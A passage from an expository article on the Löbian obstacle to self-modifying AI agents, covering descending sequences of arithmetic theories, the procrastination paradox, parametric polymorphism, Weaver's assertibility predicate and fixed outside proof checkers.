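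This trust does not lead the parent to conclude that every action is good. Kogure and Kurahashi show that if T is Σ1-sound, adding local reflection for T yields no new Σ1 theorems. For an "eventually" goal and a Δ0 action, b → G is Σ1, so the parent and the successor can prove it for the same actions. In the reservoir example, where the goal is Π1, the parent can prove that A0 will not open the inlet. To open it, A0 would need a proof in T of c → G. By the parent's axiom, c → G would then be true, but a calculation in T shows that opening the inlet causes an overflow. The successor has no such axiom about T, so it cannot use this argument to approve another agent that reasons in T.

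## Chains of different theories and how much each can prove about the next

If each parent reasons in a stronger theory than its successor, the line of successors can end. In an example by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that starts seven levels above its base theory can rewrite itself only seven times. An endless line of agents would need a descending sequence, which is an infinite list of theories T0, T1, T2, … in which each proves a trust statement about the next. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not directly rule this out, because no theory on the list has to prove anything about itself.

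However, the list cannot return to an earlier theory. Suppose two kinds of agent alternate, one reasoning in S and the other in T, where S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(S). S can prove that T proves Con(S), which is a Π1 sentence. S also proves Con(T), and consistent theories prove no false Π1 sentences, so S proves Con(S). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh point out that chaining proofs in this way rules out loops of any length.

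### A sequence for consistency

Fallenstein describes a descending sequence, found with Paul Christiano, in which each theory proves the next consistent. It makes use of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are far stronger than PA. For each number n:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

Each definition mentions the next theory, which the technique behind the liar sentence makes possible. The trust statement in Tₙ is conditional on the number n not encoding a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. PA can confirm this condition by calculation, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

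It is less obvious that these theories are consistent. The following argument shows that T0 is consistent if ZFC is:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC.
2. The guard in Tₙ is then false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ is true. PA with a true axiom added is consistent, so Tₙ is consistent.
3. The extra axiom of Tₙ₋₁ is therefore true as well, so Tₙ₋₁ is consistent. Repeating this step leads back to T0.
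4. ZFC thus proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T0 is consistent. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
5. Now leave ZFC, and suppose that T0 really is inconsistent. This is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZFC proves it. By step 4, ZFC then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

Since T0 is consistent, so are the other theories. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that it was, again because the statement that it is inconsistent is a Σ1 sentence. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. All the theories are also sound, because the single axiom that each adds to PA is true.

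An endless line of agents can use this sequence for a "never" goal, with agent n reasoning in Tₙ. Each agent can prove less than the one before it, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the loss is limited, because proof theorists measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity and cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein therefore concludes that from some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal, and conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA.

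### Why the sequence needs a guard

A simpler definition, Uₙ = PA + Con(Uₙ₊₁) for every n, makes every Uₙ inconsistent. Let S be the sentence "at least one Uₙ is consistent".

1. Reason in PA + S. By S, some theory Uₙ is consistent.
2. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Uₙ proves S.
3. Uₙ therefore proves everything that PA + S proves. Since Uₙ is consistent, so is PA + S.
4. PA + S has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.
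5. PA therefore refutes S, which means that no theory on the list is consistent.

PA can prove that every theory Uₙ in this list proves Con(Uₙ₊₁), and Step 2 depends on this. PA cannot prove the corresponding fact about the guarded list. It can prove any particular case, but to prove all cases at once it would have to rule out every possible proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. As far as PA can prove, the guarded list might be finite, ending at the first contradiction in ZFC.

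The argument shows that PA cannot prove, in a single theorem, that each theory on a computable list of consistent extensions of PA proves the next one consistent. Haim Gaifman had asked whether there is a computable sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered him. As Łełyk and Walsh state the answer, such a sequence exists, even with every theory in it sound, but PA never proves that the whole sequence has this property.

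This limit does little harm to the agents, because agent n has to check only its own guard before it approves agent n + 1. It does not need a theorem that every later agent will be able to do the same. Building a further successor is one of the actions b for which agent n + 1 needs a proof of b → G, and agent n already trusts such proofs.

The construction doesn't require ZFC either. Fallenstein notes that the guard can refer to proofs of 0 = 1 in T0 itself. Someone who believes that every finite tower of consistency statements over PA is consistent can then accept the whole sequence without relying on set theory.

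### Sequences for 1-consistency

An "eventually" goal needs more than consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, construct a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent. Their theories extend elementary arithmetic, the weak fragment of PA, by a sentence φₙ that makes two claims about some number p:

- p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ2, which is PA with its induction axioms restricted to Σ2 formulas.
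- One can start from elementary arithmetic, add statements of 1-consistency for p − n rounds, and still have a 1-consistent theory.

Elementary arithmetic can check that no number up to n codes such a proof, so p must be larger than n and at least one round is left. This round lets the theory prove the 1-consistency of the next theory, which has one round fewer. IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentences, so no such p exists, every φₙ is false, and the rounds never run out. Pakhomov and Walsh show that φₙ still implies no false Π2 sentences, which is all that 1-consistency requires.

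A stronger guard gives a sequence without false axioms. The following version uses a later construction by Łełyk and Walsh, with ZFC in place of the weaker theory in their guard:

Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if every Σ1 sentence with a ZFC proof coded by a number up to n is true, then Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent."

Suppose ZFC proves no false Σ1 sentences. Then the guard is true for every n, and Tₙ can prove it using an example for each of the finitely many sentences involved. So Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent.

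The earlier consistency proof still works when "consistent" is replaced with "1-consistent", though its last step now uses the generalisation of Gödel's second theorem to 1-consistency. The extra axioms are again all true, so the theories are sound, meaning they prove nothing false. An infinite sequence of agents can therefore reason in these theories while pursuing "eventually" and "always again" goals.

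### No computable sequence for 2-consistency

The next level is out of reach. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no computable list of theories starts with a 2-consistent theory and has each theory prove the next 2-consistent. Let DS be the sentence "some program produces such a list". For theories that extend PA, the proof runs as follows:

1. Reason in PA + DS. Take a list T0, T1, T2, … of this kind, and drop T0 from it.
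2. Each theory on the shorter list still proves the next one 2-consistent. This fact is a true Π2 sentence, because it has the form "for every n, there is a proof".
3. T0 is 2-consistent, so adding this true Π2 sentence to T0 does not produce a contradiction.
4. T0 also proves that T1 is 2-consistent. With the sentence added, T0 therefore proves that the shorter list is an example of what DS describes.
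5. So DS is a theorem of a consistent theory that extends PA, and PA + DS is consistent.
6. PA + DS has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes DS.

Step 3 requires at least 2-consistency because a theory that is only 1-consistent may contradict a true Π2 sentence. At lower levels, the argument would still work if PA could already prove the sentence in step 2, since T0 would then prove it too. Pakhomov and Walsh use this variant to give a new proof that PA cannot prove the whole descent of a sequence for consistency.

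The same threshold applies to the guards. A guard for 2-consistency would be a Σ2 sentence stating that the Σ2 sentences with ZFC proofs up to n are true. Unlike a true Σ1 sentence, a true Σ2 sentence may be unprovable in Tₙ, so Tₙ might be unable to remove its own guard.

### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov separately asked whether a sequence for 2-consistency exists if it need not be computable. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) poses the question for limit-recursive sequences, in which a program may revise each entry finitely many times before settling on it.

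 Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula defines the list:

- **The formula gives the axioms of each theory.** A sequence for 2-consistency can have a Π1 definition but not a Σ1 definition. The Π1 definition is enough for a limit-recursive list: the program includes every candidate axiom at first and removes it if a counterexample turns up.
- **The formula gives a program that prints the axioms of each theory.** Each theory must prove that whatever program comes next on the list prints a 2-consistent theory. A sequence can then have a Π2 definition but not a Σ2 definition. This excludes limit-recursive lists, which always have a Σ2 definition.

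In a third version, each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next program without using the definition of the list. Łełyk and Walsh show that the list again cannot have a Σ2 definition if each theory also proves that the list has a next entry.

These sequences are of little use to agents in a computable world. Each parent there computes its successor's program, so the theories of the successive agents form a computable list, and the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh applies.

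Pakhomov and Walsh consider a still stronger kind of soundness, for theories that describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves, meaning one of the form "for every set of numbers, …", is true. No infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, even an uncomputable one, has each theory prove the next Π¹₁-sound. They offer this as an explanation of why the theories mathematicians use seem to be ordered by strength with no endless descent, while the known descending sequences all rely on artificial devices such as guards.

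### Full reflection at the price of false theorems

If the theories only have to be consistent, each can prove full reflection for the next. Albert Visser published such a sequence in 1988. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, Vₙ includes every instance of uniform reflection for Vₙ₊₁ as long as no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 report also contains a sequence in which each theory proves the next sound. Fallenstein notes that these theories are consistent but unsound.

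Łełyk and Walsh state that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent. One can show this by adapting the argument against unguarded lists, with PA as the base theory and S as the sentence "ZF is consistent, and some theory on the list is 1-consistent".

1. Reason in PA + S. ZF is consistent, so every guard is true and every theory on the list proves the next one 1-consistent.
2. Let Vₙ be 1-consistent. Con(ZF) is a true Π1 sentence, so Vₙ + Con(ZF) is consistent.
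3. Vₙ + Con(ZF) proves that Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent, so it proves S. Therefore PA + S is consistent.
4. PA + S has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
5. PA therefore proves that if ZF is consistent, no theory on the list is 1-consistent.

But Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. Together with line 5, this means Vₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is false if ZF is consistent. An agent that reasons in Vₙ could therefore leave the heating off while it waits for a machine to find a contradiction in ZF, and its parent would approve. The agents would still be reliable for a "never" goal, because their theories are consistent.

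### The procrastination paradox

False theorems of this kind can make a whole line of agents fail at a simple task. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, it will later either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

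An agent can carry out this reasoning formally if its theory includes uniform reflection for itself. An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC cannot, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle from Löb's theorem as solving the paradox in ZFC. They also report that almost the same paradox arises in a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs.

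The paradox also affects agents with different theories. Suppose that agent n reasons in Tₙ and follows this rule: if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, leave it, and otherwise press it. Let P(n) be the sentence "agent n or a later agent presses the button". Agent n presses exactly when Tₙ does not prove P(n + 1). So P(n) is true if either Tₙ does not prove P(n + 1) or P(n + 1) is true. In symbols, with □ₙ for provability in Tₙ:

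P(n) ↔ (□ₙP(n + 1) → P(n + 1))

The right-hand side is an instance of reflection for Tₙ. Proving that agent n or a later agent will press the button is therefore the same as proving that if Tₙ proves P(n + 1), then P(n + 1) is true. If each theory can prove this about the next, then every Tₙ proves P(n + 1), and every agent leaves the button unpressed. All the sentences P(n) are then false, although the theories prove them.

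### Why the button goal is Σ2

The class of P(n) determines how much trust leads to this failure. "Agent m presses" means that for every number p, p does not code a proof of P(m + 1) in Tₘ. A machine can check each p, so this sentence is Π1. P(n) adds "there is an agent m, numbered n or higher" in front, which makes it Σ2. Each agent's decision here depends on an unbounded search, so "someone presses the button" is not the "eventually" goal it resembles. These agents are idealised, since no program can confirm by searching that a proof does not exist.

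If each theory proves the next one Σ2-sound, all the agents leave the button unpressed, and T0 proves the false Σ2 sentence P(1), so T0 is not 2-consistent. The paradox gives another proof that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. The sequence has to be computable because otherwise a machine might be unable to check whether p codes a proof in Tₘ, and P(n) might not be Σ2.

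If the theories are sound, as they are in the guarded sequences for consistency and 1-consistency, some agent presses the button. If none did, T0 would have proved P(1), which would be false. These theories cannot prove enough about one another for every agent to justify waiting.

### Agents with a limited search

A real agent has to stop searching eventually. Suppose that agent n considers only proofs up to a length that it can calculate from n, and presses the button if it finds none. Simulating agent n is then enough to determine whether it presses, so "agent n or a later agent presses" is a Σ1 sentence. Trusting that a theory is 1-consistent is enough to trust its proof of this sentence, and there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent.

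Every Tₙ in that sequence now proves that a later agent will press. The theories are sound, so this theorem is true and some agent does press, even though the situation resembles the paradox. That agent's theory proves that waiting is acceptable, but every such proof exceeds the agent's length limit. The guard is one reason proofs can become so long, because removing it in Tₙ requires finding examples for all the Σ1 sentences with ZFC proofs up to n, which takes more and more work as n grows.

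Limiting the proof search does not help if the theories are unsound. Visser's guards can be checked mechanically using only the numbers up to n. If the agents' search limits start high enough and grow fast enough, every agent that reasons in one of Visser's theories finds its proof in time, and nobody presses the button.

Even with sound theories, the button may stay unpressed for a very long time. Designers who care about the delay can make the reward for pressing shrink with time. Suppose pressing is worth 1 on day 0, 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, and so on. If the button is still unpressed after day 2, the most anyone can still earn is 1/8, which refutes the claim that waiting will earn at least 1/4. Fallenstein and Soares show that, with computable discounted rewards, the claim that an action does at least as well as the fallback is a Π1 sentence. It states that at every time, the action's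 reward so far plus the most it could still earn is at least what the fallback has earned by any time. Agents that compare actions this way can therefore use the guarded sequence for consistency.

### How far each kind of trust extends

The table covers computable sequences and uses the earlier classification of goals.

| What each theory proves about the next | Does an endless sequence exist? | Goals for which the agents are reliable |
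|---|---|---|
| It is consistent. | Yes, with sound theories | Deadlines and "never" |
| It is 1-consistent. | Yes, with sound theories | Also "eventually" and "always again" |
| It is 2-consistent. | Not if the first theory is 2-consistent | "Eventually for ever" would need this level. |
| It is sound for all sentences. | Yes, but the theories in Visser's sequence prove false Σ1 sentences | Deadlines and "never" only |

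### One theory with a step counter

Fallenstein also proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets parent and successor share a single theory. The theory, here called Q, is PA with a new symbol K. K stands for a natural number, but no axiom specifies which one. For each formula φ(x), Q has the axiom:

If K > 0 and Q proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

This axiom is a form of reflection whose conclusion is one step weaker. For example, if Q proves that a reservoir is safe for K days, the axiom implies only that it is safe for K − 1 days.

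The axioms are true whichever number K stands for. If K is 0, they are true because the condition K > 0 fails. If they are all true when K is 5, they are also all true when K is 6. This is because everything Q proves is then true when K is 5, so if Q proves φ(K), φ(5) is true, which is what the axiom requires when K is 6. The same argument works from any number to the next.

Q avoids the collapse from Löb's theorem because it cannot prove K > 0. If it could, substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the axiom would let Q prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons in Q therefore has to allow that K may be 0, in which case the axioms provide no trust.

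A goal can be worded so that this case is harmless. Suppose that the agents want a reservoir never to overflow, and each day's agent may act only on a proof in Q that the reservoir will be safe for K days, counting that day. Today's agent wants to hand over to an identical agent tomorrow. Leaving aside the case in which tomorrow's agent finds no proof and does nothing, it can reason as follows:

1. If K is 0, there are no days to consider and nothing to prove.
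2. If K > 0, tomorrow's agent will have a proof in Q that its action keeps the reservoir safe for K days from tomorrow.
3. By the trust axiom, that action keeps the reservoir safe for K − 1 days from tomorrow.
4. The reservoir is also safe today, which today's agent proves separately. So it is safe for K days from today.

Tomorrow's agent has the same theory and rule, so it can approve another identical agent in the same way. The counter never runs out because no agent starts from a particular number. Since the theorems of Q are true for every value of K, someone reasoning outside Q can conclude that the reservoir is safe for any number of days. The agents cannot draw this conclusion from their proofs, because within Q the symbol K stands for only one number.

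The method does not extend to a goal such as "the button gets pressed some day". This sentence does not mention K, so an agent that wants to leave the button to an identical successor has to prove it even for K = 0, where the trust axiom does not help. Letting the agents assume K > 0 does not solve the problem. If the successor proves "if K > 0, the button gets pressed", the trust axiom lets the parent conclude only "if K > 1, the button gets pressed". The parent would then need to assume K > 1, its own parent would need K > 2, and a line that starts with any particular assumption would again run out after finitely many generations.

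## Acting on provability without believing that it implies truth

The agents discussed so far act only on a proof of b → G, and the proposed fixes change the theory in which they look for that proof. A designer can instead keep the theory and change the agent's rule for acting, or replace trust in proofs with another kind of trust.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

In Weaver's cases of the assistant's report and the unmanageably long proof, the machine M can prove □A but may act only on a proof of A. Weaver told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, that these situations are paradoxes only in the sense of being highly counterintuitive. He points out that changing the rule so that a proof of □A permits any action that a proof of A permits resolves both cases.

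If T is 1-consistent, the wider rule permits no new actions. □A is a Σ1 sentence, so if T proves □A, then □A is true, which means that T proves A. The wider rule only saves M the work of finding or checking the longer proof of A.

If T is not 1-consistent, the wider rule can be disastrous. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA + ¬Con(PA) itself proves every sentence. So it proves □(c → G), where c is "A0 opens the inlet" and G is "the reservoir never overflows". An agent with this theory was reliable for "never" goals under the original rule, because the theory is consistent, but it may flood the valley under the wider rule. To act on □A reliably, an agent therefore needs a 1-consistent theory, even for goals that otherwise need only consistency.

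### One box fewer in each generation

The wider rule does let a parent approve some successors that reason in its own theory. Suppose that A0 can pull any of three levers and follows the original rule, and that a calculation of known length settles whether it pulls a given lever. For each lever b, the parent can argue in T:

1. If A0 pulls b, it has found a proof of b → G, so □(b → G).
2. If A0 does not pull b, a calculation in T confirms this. T then proves ¬b, and b → G follows from ¬b, so again □(b → G).
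3. Either way, □(b → G).

The parent can combine the three results to prove that "every lever A0 pulls achieves the goal" is provable. The wider rule allows the parent to act on this proof, which does not use line 2 of the parent's old derivation.

However, A0 follows a stricter rule than its parent. If A0 also acted on proofs of □(b → G), step 1 would yield only □□(b → G), and the parent would need a rule that accepts two boxes. In general, a parent that accepts up to k + 1 boxes can approve a successor that accepts up to k. All the agents reason in T, so successors lose no mathematical strength. But the line still ends after finitely many successors, because each accepts fewer boxes than its parent.

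Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered stacks of boxes, and the obvious way to keep the line of successors going is to accept a stack of any finite height. A parent that examines a successor with this rule learns only that □ⁿ(b → G) holds for some number n, where □ⁿ means n boxes in a row. It would have to turn this into a stack of some particular height. Suppose T could prove that n + 1 boxes always reduce to n. Then T would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove □ⁿ⊥. A 1-consistent theory cannot prove □ⁿ⊥, because it proves φ whenever it proves □φ, so removing the boxes one at a time would give a proof of ⊥.

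*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes the same difficulty for an AI that reads a theorem prover's results on a screen. An AI that accepts stacks of any height can use a lemma from the screen if the prover also shows the height of the stack, but not if the prover leaves the height out, even though the prover works in exactly the same way in both cases.

The essay defends this caution with a story. A mathematician accepts a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor has proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor had proved it, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons in the same system, yet nobody has proved the theorem except by citing the previous person's proof. Having each prover display a number prevents this. A prover that relies on another prover's screen showing 1,584 must show at least 1,585, so the chain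 leads back to an actual proof after finitely many steps.

The essay argues that even if the real world has no infinite chain of advisors, ordinary mathematics can describe worlds that have one. If a system of reasoning led to false conclusions in such a world, someone could translate the description of that world into a formal proof of a contradiction.

### Two conditions that the boxes miss

The three-lever argument also fails when A0 has unboundedly many actions. The parent can then prove ∀b □(b → G), meaning that each case has a proof, but its rule requires □∀b (b → G), a single proof that covers all cases. Weaver uses a condition of this form to show that accepting □A is not enough.

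Weaver's earlier example shows that the gap is real. T proves that every instance of Con(T) has a proof. But if T proved □Con(T), it would also prove □⊥, because T can prove Gödel's second theorem. A 1-consistent T therefore never proves □Con(T), nor the same statement with more boxes in front.

Weaver's other troublesome condition is a disjunction. Suppose M has proved A ∨ □A. M should act whether A is true or provable, but the rule doesn't permit it to, because M has proved neither A nor □A. Con(T) is again an example. T proves "T is consistent, or T proves Con(T)", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, but a 1-consistent T proves neither half on its own.

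Simply ignoring the boxes does not work. PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, which is a true statement about proofs. Removing the boxes gives Con(PA) → ⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent.

To cover disjunctions and stacks of unknown height together, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a criterion that refers to itself. For each action b, let C(b) be a sentence for which T proves

C(b) ↔ ((b → G) ∨ □C(b)).

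An agent may take action b if it proves C(b), which is equivalent to "b achieves the goal, or C(b) is provable". C(b) follows from b → G, from □(b → G), and from the same statement with any number of additional boxes, but it also follows from □C(b) alone. T therefore proves □C(b) → C(b), and by Löb's theorem it proves C(b) for every action, including opening the inlet.

A parent with this rule can approve a successor with the same rule, but it can also approve anything else. T has not proved anything false, since C(c) is true simply because T proves it. Like the advisors' theorem, the proof is defective because its only ground is that a proof exists.

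### Assuming that one's own theory is consistent

A parent can easily prove that if its own theory is reliable, then so is a successor that uses the same theory. This suggests a rule that lets an agent act on conditional results: take action b if the agent's theory T proves Con(T) → (b → G).

The rule assumes that T is consistent, but this assumption is not part of T. A proof in T of Con(T) → (b → G) amounts to a proof of b → G in T + Con(T), so an agent with the new rule behaves exactly like an ordinary proof-based agent that reasons in T + Con(T). That theory is consistent as long as T is 1-consistent. The rule is easy to confuse with a theory that has its own consistency as an axiom, U = T + Con(U), which is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

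For a "never" goal, this agent can approve a successor that follows the original rule in T. To see what it needs in order to approve a successor with the new rule, let G be Π1 and let b be an action that a calculation can confirm:

1. If A0 takes b, T proves Con(T) → (b → G).
2. Suppose A0 takes b and G is false. Then ¬(b → G) is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it.
3. T therefore proves ¬Con(T).
4. So T + Con(T) is inconsistent.

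The parent can exclude this failure if it knows Con(T + Con(T)). But its rule allows it to assume only Con(T), and by Gödel's theorem T + Con(T) does not prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, applied to T + Con(T), the parent can trust a proof of b → G in advance only if it can already prove b → G from Con(T).

Adding Con(T + Con(T)) to the assumptions does not help, because a successor with the same rule would add it too, and the parent would then need another assumption. Assuming the consistency of an idealised agent with unlimited computing power does not help either. More computing power may uncover a contradiction sooner, but whether one exists depends only on the axioms and rules of inference.

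### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own remedy introduces a new kind of trust. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, this means a proof in the informal sense of a conclusive argument, which need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. Weaver adds a predicate to the language for this notion, written here as W(A), with the following axioms:

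- W(A ∨ B) holds exactly when W(A) or W(B) does.
- W(A ∧ B) holds exactly when W(A) and W(B) both do.
- If W(A(n)) holds for some n, then W("there is an n with A(n)") holds.
- W("for all n, A(n)") holds exactly when W(A(n)) holds for every n.
- If W(A → B) and W(A) hold, so does W(B).
- **Capture:** A → W(A).

The list omits the converse of capture, W(A) → A, which Weaver calls release. Accepting release would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that use release itself.

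A version of the liar sentence shows what omitting release achieves. Let L be equivalent to ¬W(L), "this sentence is not assertible". If L were true, W(L) would be false, but capture would make W(L) true. So L is false. With release, the falsity of L would give ¬W(L), which is equivalent to L, and the system would be inconsistent. Without release, the argument proves only ¬L. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W, because assuming W(L) ∨ ¬W(L) would make 0 = 1 assertible.

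Let S be a theory of arithmetic that includes PA, and let S_W be S with these axioms, induction for the larger language, and one further axiom stating that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. Weaver proves that S_W then proves, in a single sentence, that all its own theorems are assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line:

1. Every axiom is assertible. The further axiom covers the others, and capture covers the further axiom.
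2. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B.
3. Therefore every line of every proof in S_W is assertible.

S_W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because S_W proves W(Con(S_W)) and not Con(S_W).

Weaver then lets W(A) justify any action that A would justify. Both troublesome conditions now permit action. M infers ∀n W(A(n)) from ∀n □A(n), and then infers W("for all n, A(n)"). M also infers W(A) from A ∨ □A, because each disjunct gives W(A).

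### From assertible to true

Acting on W(A) is safe only if A is true whenever S_W proves W(A). S_W cannot prove this in general, but Weaver proves from outside S_W that it holds for sentences of arithmetic if the axioms of S are true. In that case, if A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S_W does not prove A, W(A), W(W(A)) or any deeper nesting of W. It is not enough for S to be consistent. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), then S_W proves that it proves 0 = 1, and so it proves W(0 = 1).

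The parent can use W where the plain boxes failed. Suppose A0 acts only on a proof in S_W of b → G, and has unboundedly many actions, each of which can be confirmed or ruled out by calculation. If A0 takes b, then b → G is provable and hence assertible. If A0 does not take b, then b → G is true, and capture makes it assertible. The parent concludes ∀b W(b → G), and so W(∀b (b → G)), which satisfies the new rule.

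But a successor that acts on W(b → G) lets the parent conclude only W(W(b → G)), so the parent again has to accept one more nested W than its successor does. A general rule for inferring W(A) from W(W(A)) would remove this difference, but Weaver's axioms do not provide one.

Weaver's solution uses an infinite list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each defined as one more than the next. Agent i may act if it proves that its action leads to G with κᵢ copies of W in front. Since κᵢ is κᵢ₊₁ + 1, agent i can approve agent i + 1. All the agents share one theory. Adding the constants to the base theory causes no contradiction, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of them, and those can be assigned ordinary numbers.

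The constants cannot all be ordinary numbers, though, since no infinite list of ordinary numbers keeps decreasing. This limits the assurance a licence gives, because Weaver's safety theorem excludes false sentences behind any ordinary number of Ws but does not cover κ₁ copies.

The procrastination paradox can therefore return. Suppose each agent presses the button only if it finds no proof that it may activate the next agent. Each agent can prove that its successor will do something and that whatever the successor does will have a licence. Weaver's derivation therefore permits every activation, and no agent presses the button, even though all the licences are formally valid.

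Weaver concedes that the construction has a nonstandard flavour, and thinks the delegation problem, as currently posed, probably has no standard solution. A more modest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. A self-modifying machine could then rewrite its theorem prover but not the parts of its program that control its actions.

### Keeping truth and giving up introspection

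Weaver keeps strong principles about how assertibility combines and drops the step from assertibility to truth. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, makes a different choice for logics of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge contain "what I know is true" and "if I know something, I know that I know it". The second, positive introspection, corresponds to D3, the third condition in the proof of Löb's theorem. If an agent using such a logic can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows everything. The usual logic of belief has a similar defect, since an agent that believes its beliefs are consistent ends up believing a contradiction.

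Ahrenbach blocks the proof of Löb's theorem by removing positive introspection. Knowledge still implies truth, beliefs remain consistent, and an agent believes something only if it considers it possible that it knows it. But the logic's principles about knowledge can still lead to a contradiction. Montague's argument derives one from the principles that knowledge implies truth and that an agent knows every theorem, both of which this logic keeps, together with a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". Ahrenbach insists that realistic agents can understand such sentences.

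The belief half avoids Montague's argument because beliefs may be false. For the same reason, it does not help a parent that has established only that its successor will believe b → G.

### Soundness as an unstated belief

One possible reply is that the parent already has the trust it needs. An agent that acts on its proofs already treats its theory as reliable, just as a chess program follows the rules of chess without containing a statement that those rules are correct. Soundness is about how the theory's symbols relate to the world, so perhaps it belongs outside the theory, as a belief that covers every proof in T, whoever finds it.

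This is a fair description of proof-based agents, but it leaves open what the parent should do differently:

- If the belief changes neither what the parent proves nor when it acts, the parent is still the agent of the original model, and its derivation still stops at line 2.
- If the parent uses the belief as an axiom, it reasons in T plus "T is sound". It can approve successors that reason in T, but not successors that use the same extra axiom.
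- If the belief changes the rule of action, the designer has to state the new rule, which may fail in one of the ways described above.

One could also give both agents the belief that provability in T implies truth, but let them act only on proofs in T. Anyone who reasons in the larger theory, including the parent, can then see that the successor is reliable. But the parent can't build the successor on that basis, because building it is an action and the parent may act only on proofs in T.

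Built-in trust has a place, since an agent can hardly avoid trusting its own memory. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* imagines a program that saves the note "a proof of X exists", restarts, and reads the note. If the program counts the note as its own reasoning, anyone who can write to the disk can make it accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Otherwise, it has to repeat its proofs after every restart. A designer can reasonably decide to count saved sentences as proved, but this covers only sentences already on the disk, and a parent needs a general conclusion about sentences its successor has yet to prove.

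### A fixed outside checker

Designers could have a separate checker, which no agent may change, verify the successor's theory instead of asking the parent to vouch for it. *climber*, a small software project from 2026, illustrates the idea. It uses Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. A language model proposes new axioms for a simple theory T₀, along with a certificate, a Lean proof that all the new axioms are true. The kernel checks the certificate, and the axioms enter the theory only if it is valid. A general theorem, also checked in Lean, states that no theory built this way proves anything false.

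In one example, the new axioms are the reflection schema for T₀, and the certificate is a proof that T₀ is sound. The enlarged theory proves Con(T₀), which T₀ does not prove. In a typical run, the language model proposes more familiar principles, such as the rule for removing a double negation.

The system is small, as the project's documentation acknowledges. Its formulas contain no quantifiers, so they cannot express the general sentences about actions that a parent needs. Its provability symbol always refers to T₀, and it takes only one step of reflection, although the documentation outlines how to add more. T₀ fails to prove Con(T₀) because it has no rules for deriving statements about its own proofs, not because of Gödel's second theorem.

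The architecture could work for much stronger theories, but the checker could never certify a successor whose theory is as strong as the checker's own. Suppose the checker proved that a theory T′ is sound, and T′ included every arithmetical theorem that the checker can prove. The checker could then prove Con(T′), so T′ would prove it too, and T′ would be inconsistent.

Within this limit, the line of agents can continue indefinitely. Once the checker has certified T, each agent can hand over to another that reasons in T, if the designers' rule requires only a certificate for the theory. No agent has to prove that the rule is good, but the designers must believe it from outside, and the checker must remain in place. If a successor wants to replace the checker with one of equal strength, the original problem returns.

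A checker must also reject some good proposals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. The result resembles Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide nontrivial questions about the behaviour of all programs. The paper's remedy is to restrict the task, for example to finitely many proposals and evaluations of bounded length. A checker that requires a proof does not have to judge every case, because it rejects any change submitted without a valid one, however good the change may be.

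### Agents that maximise expected utility

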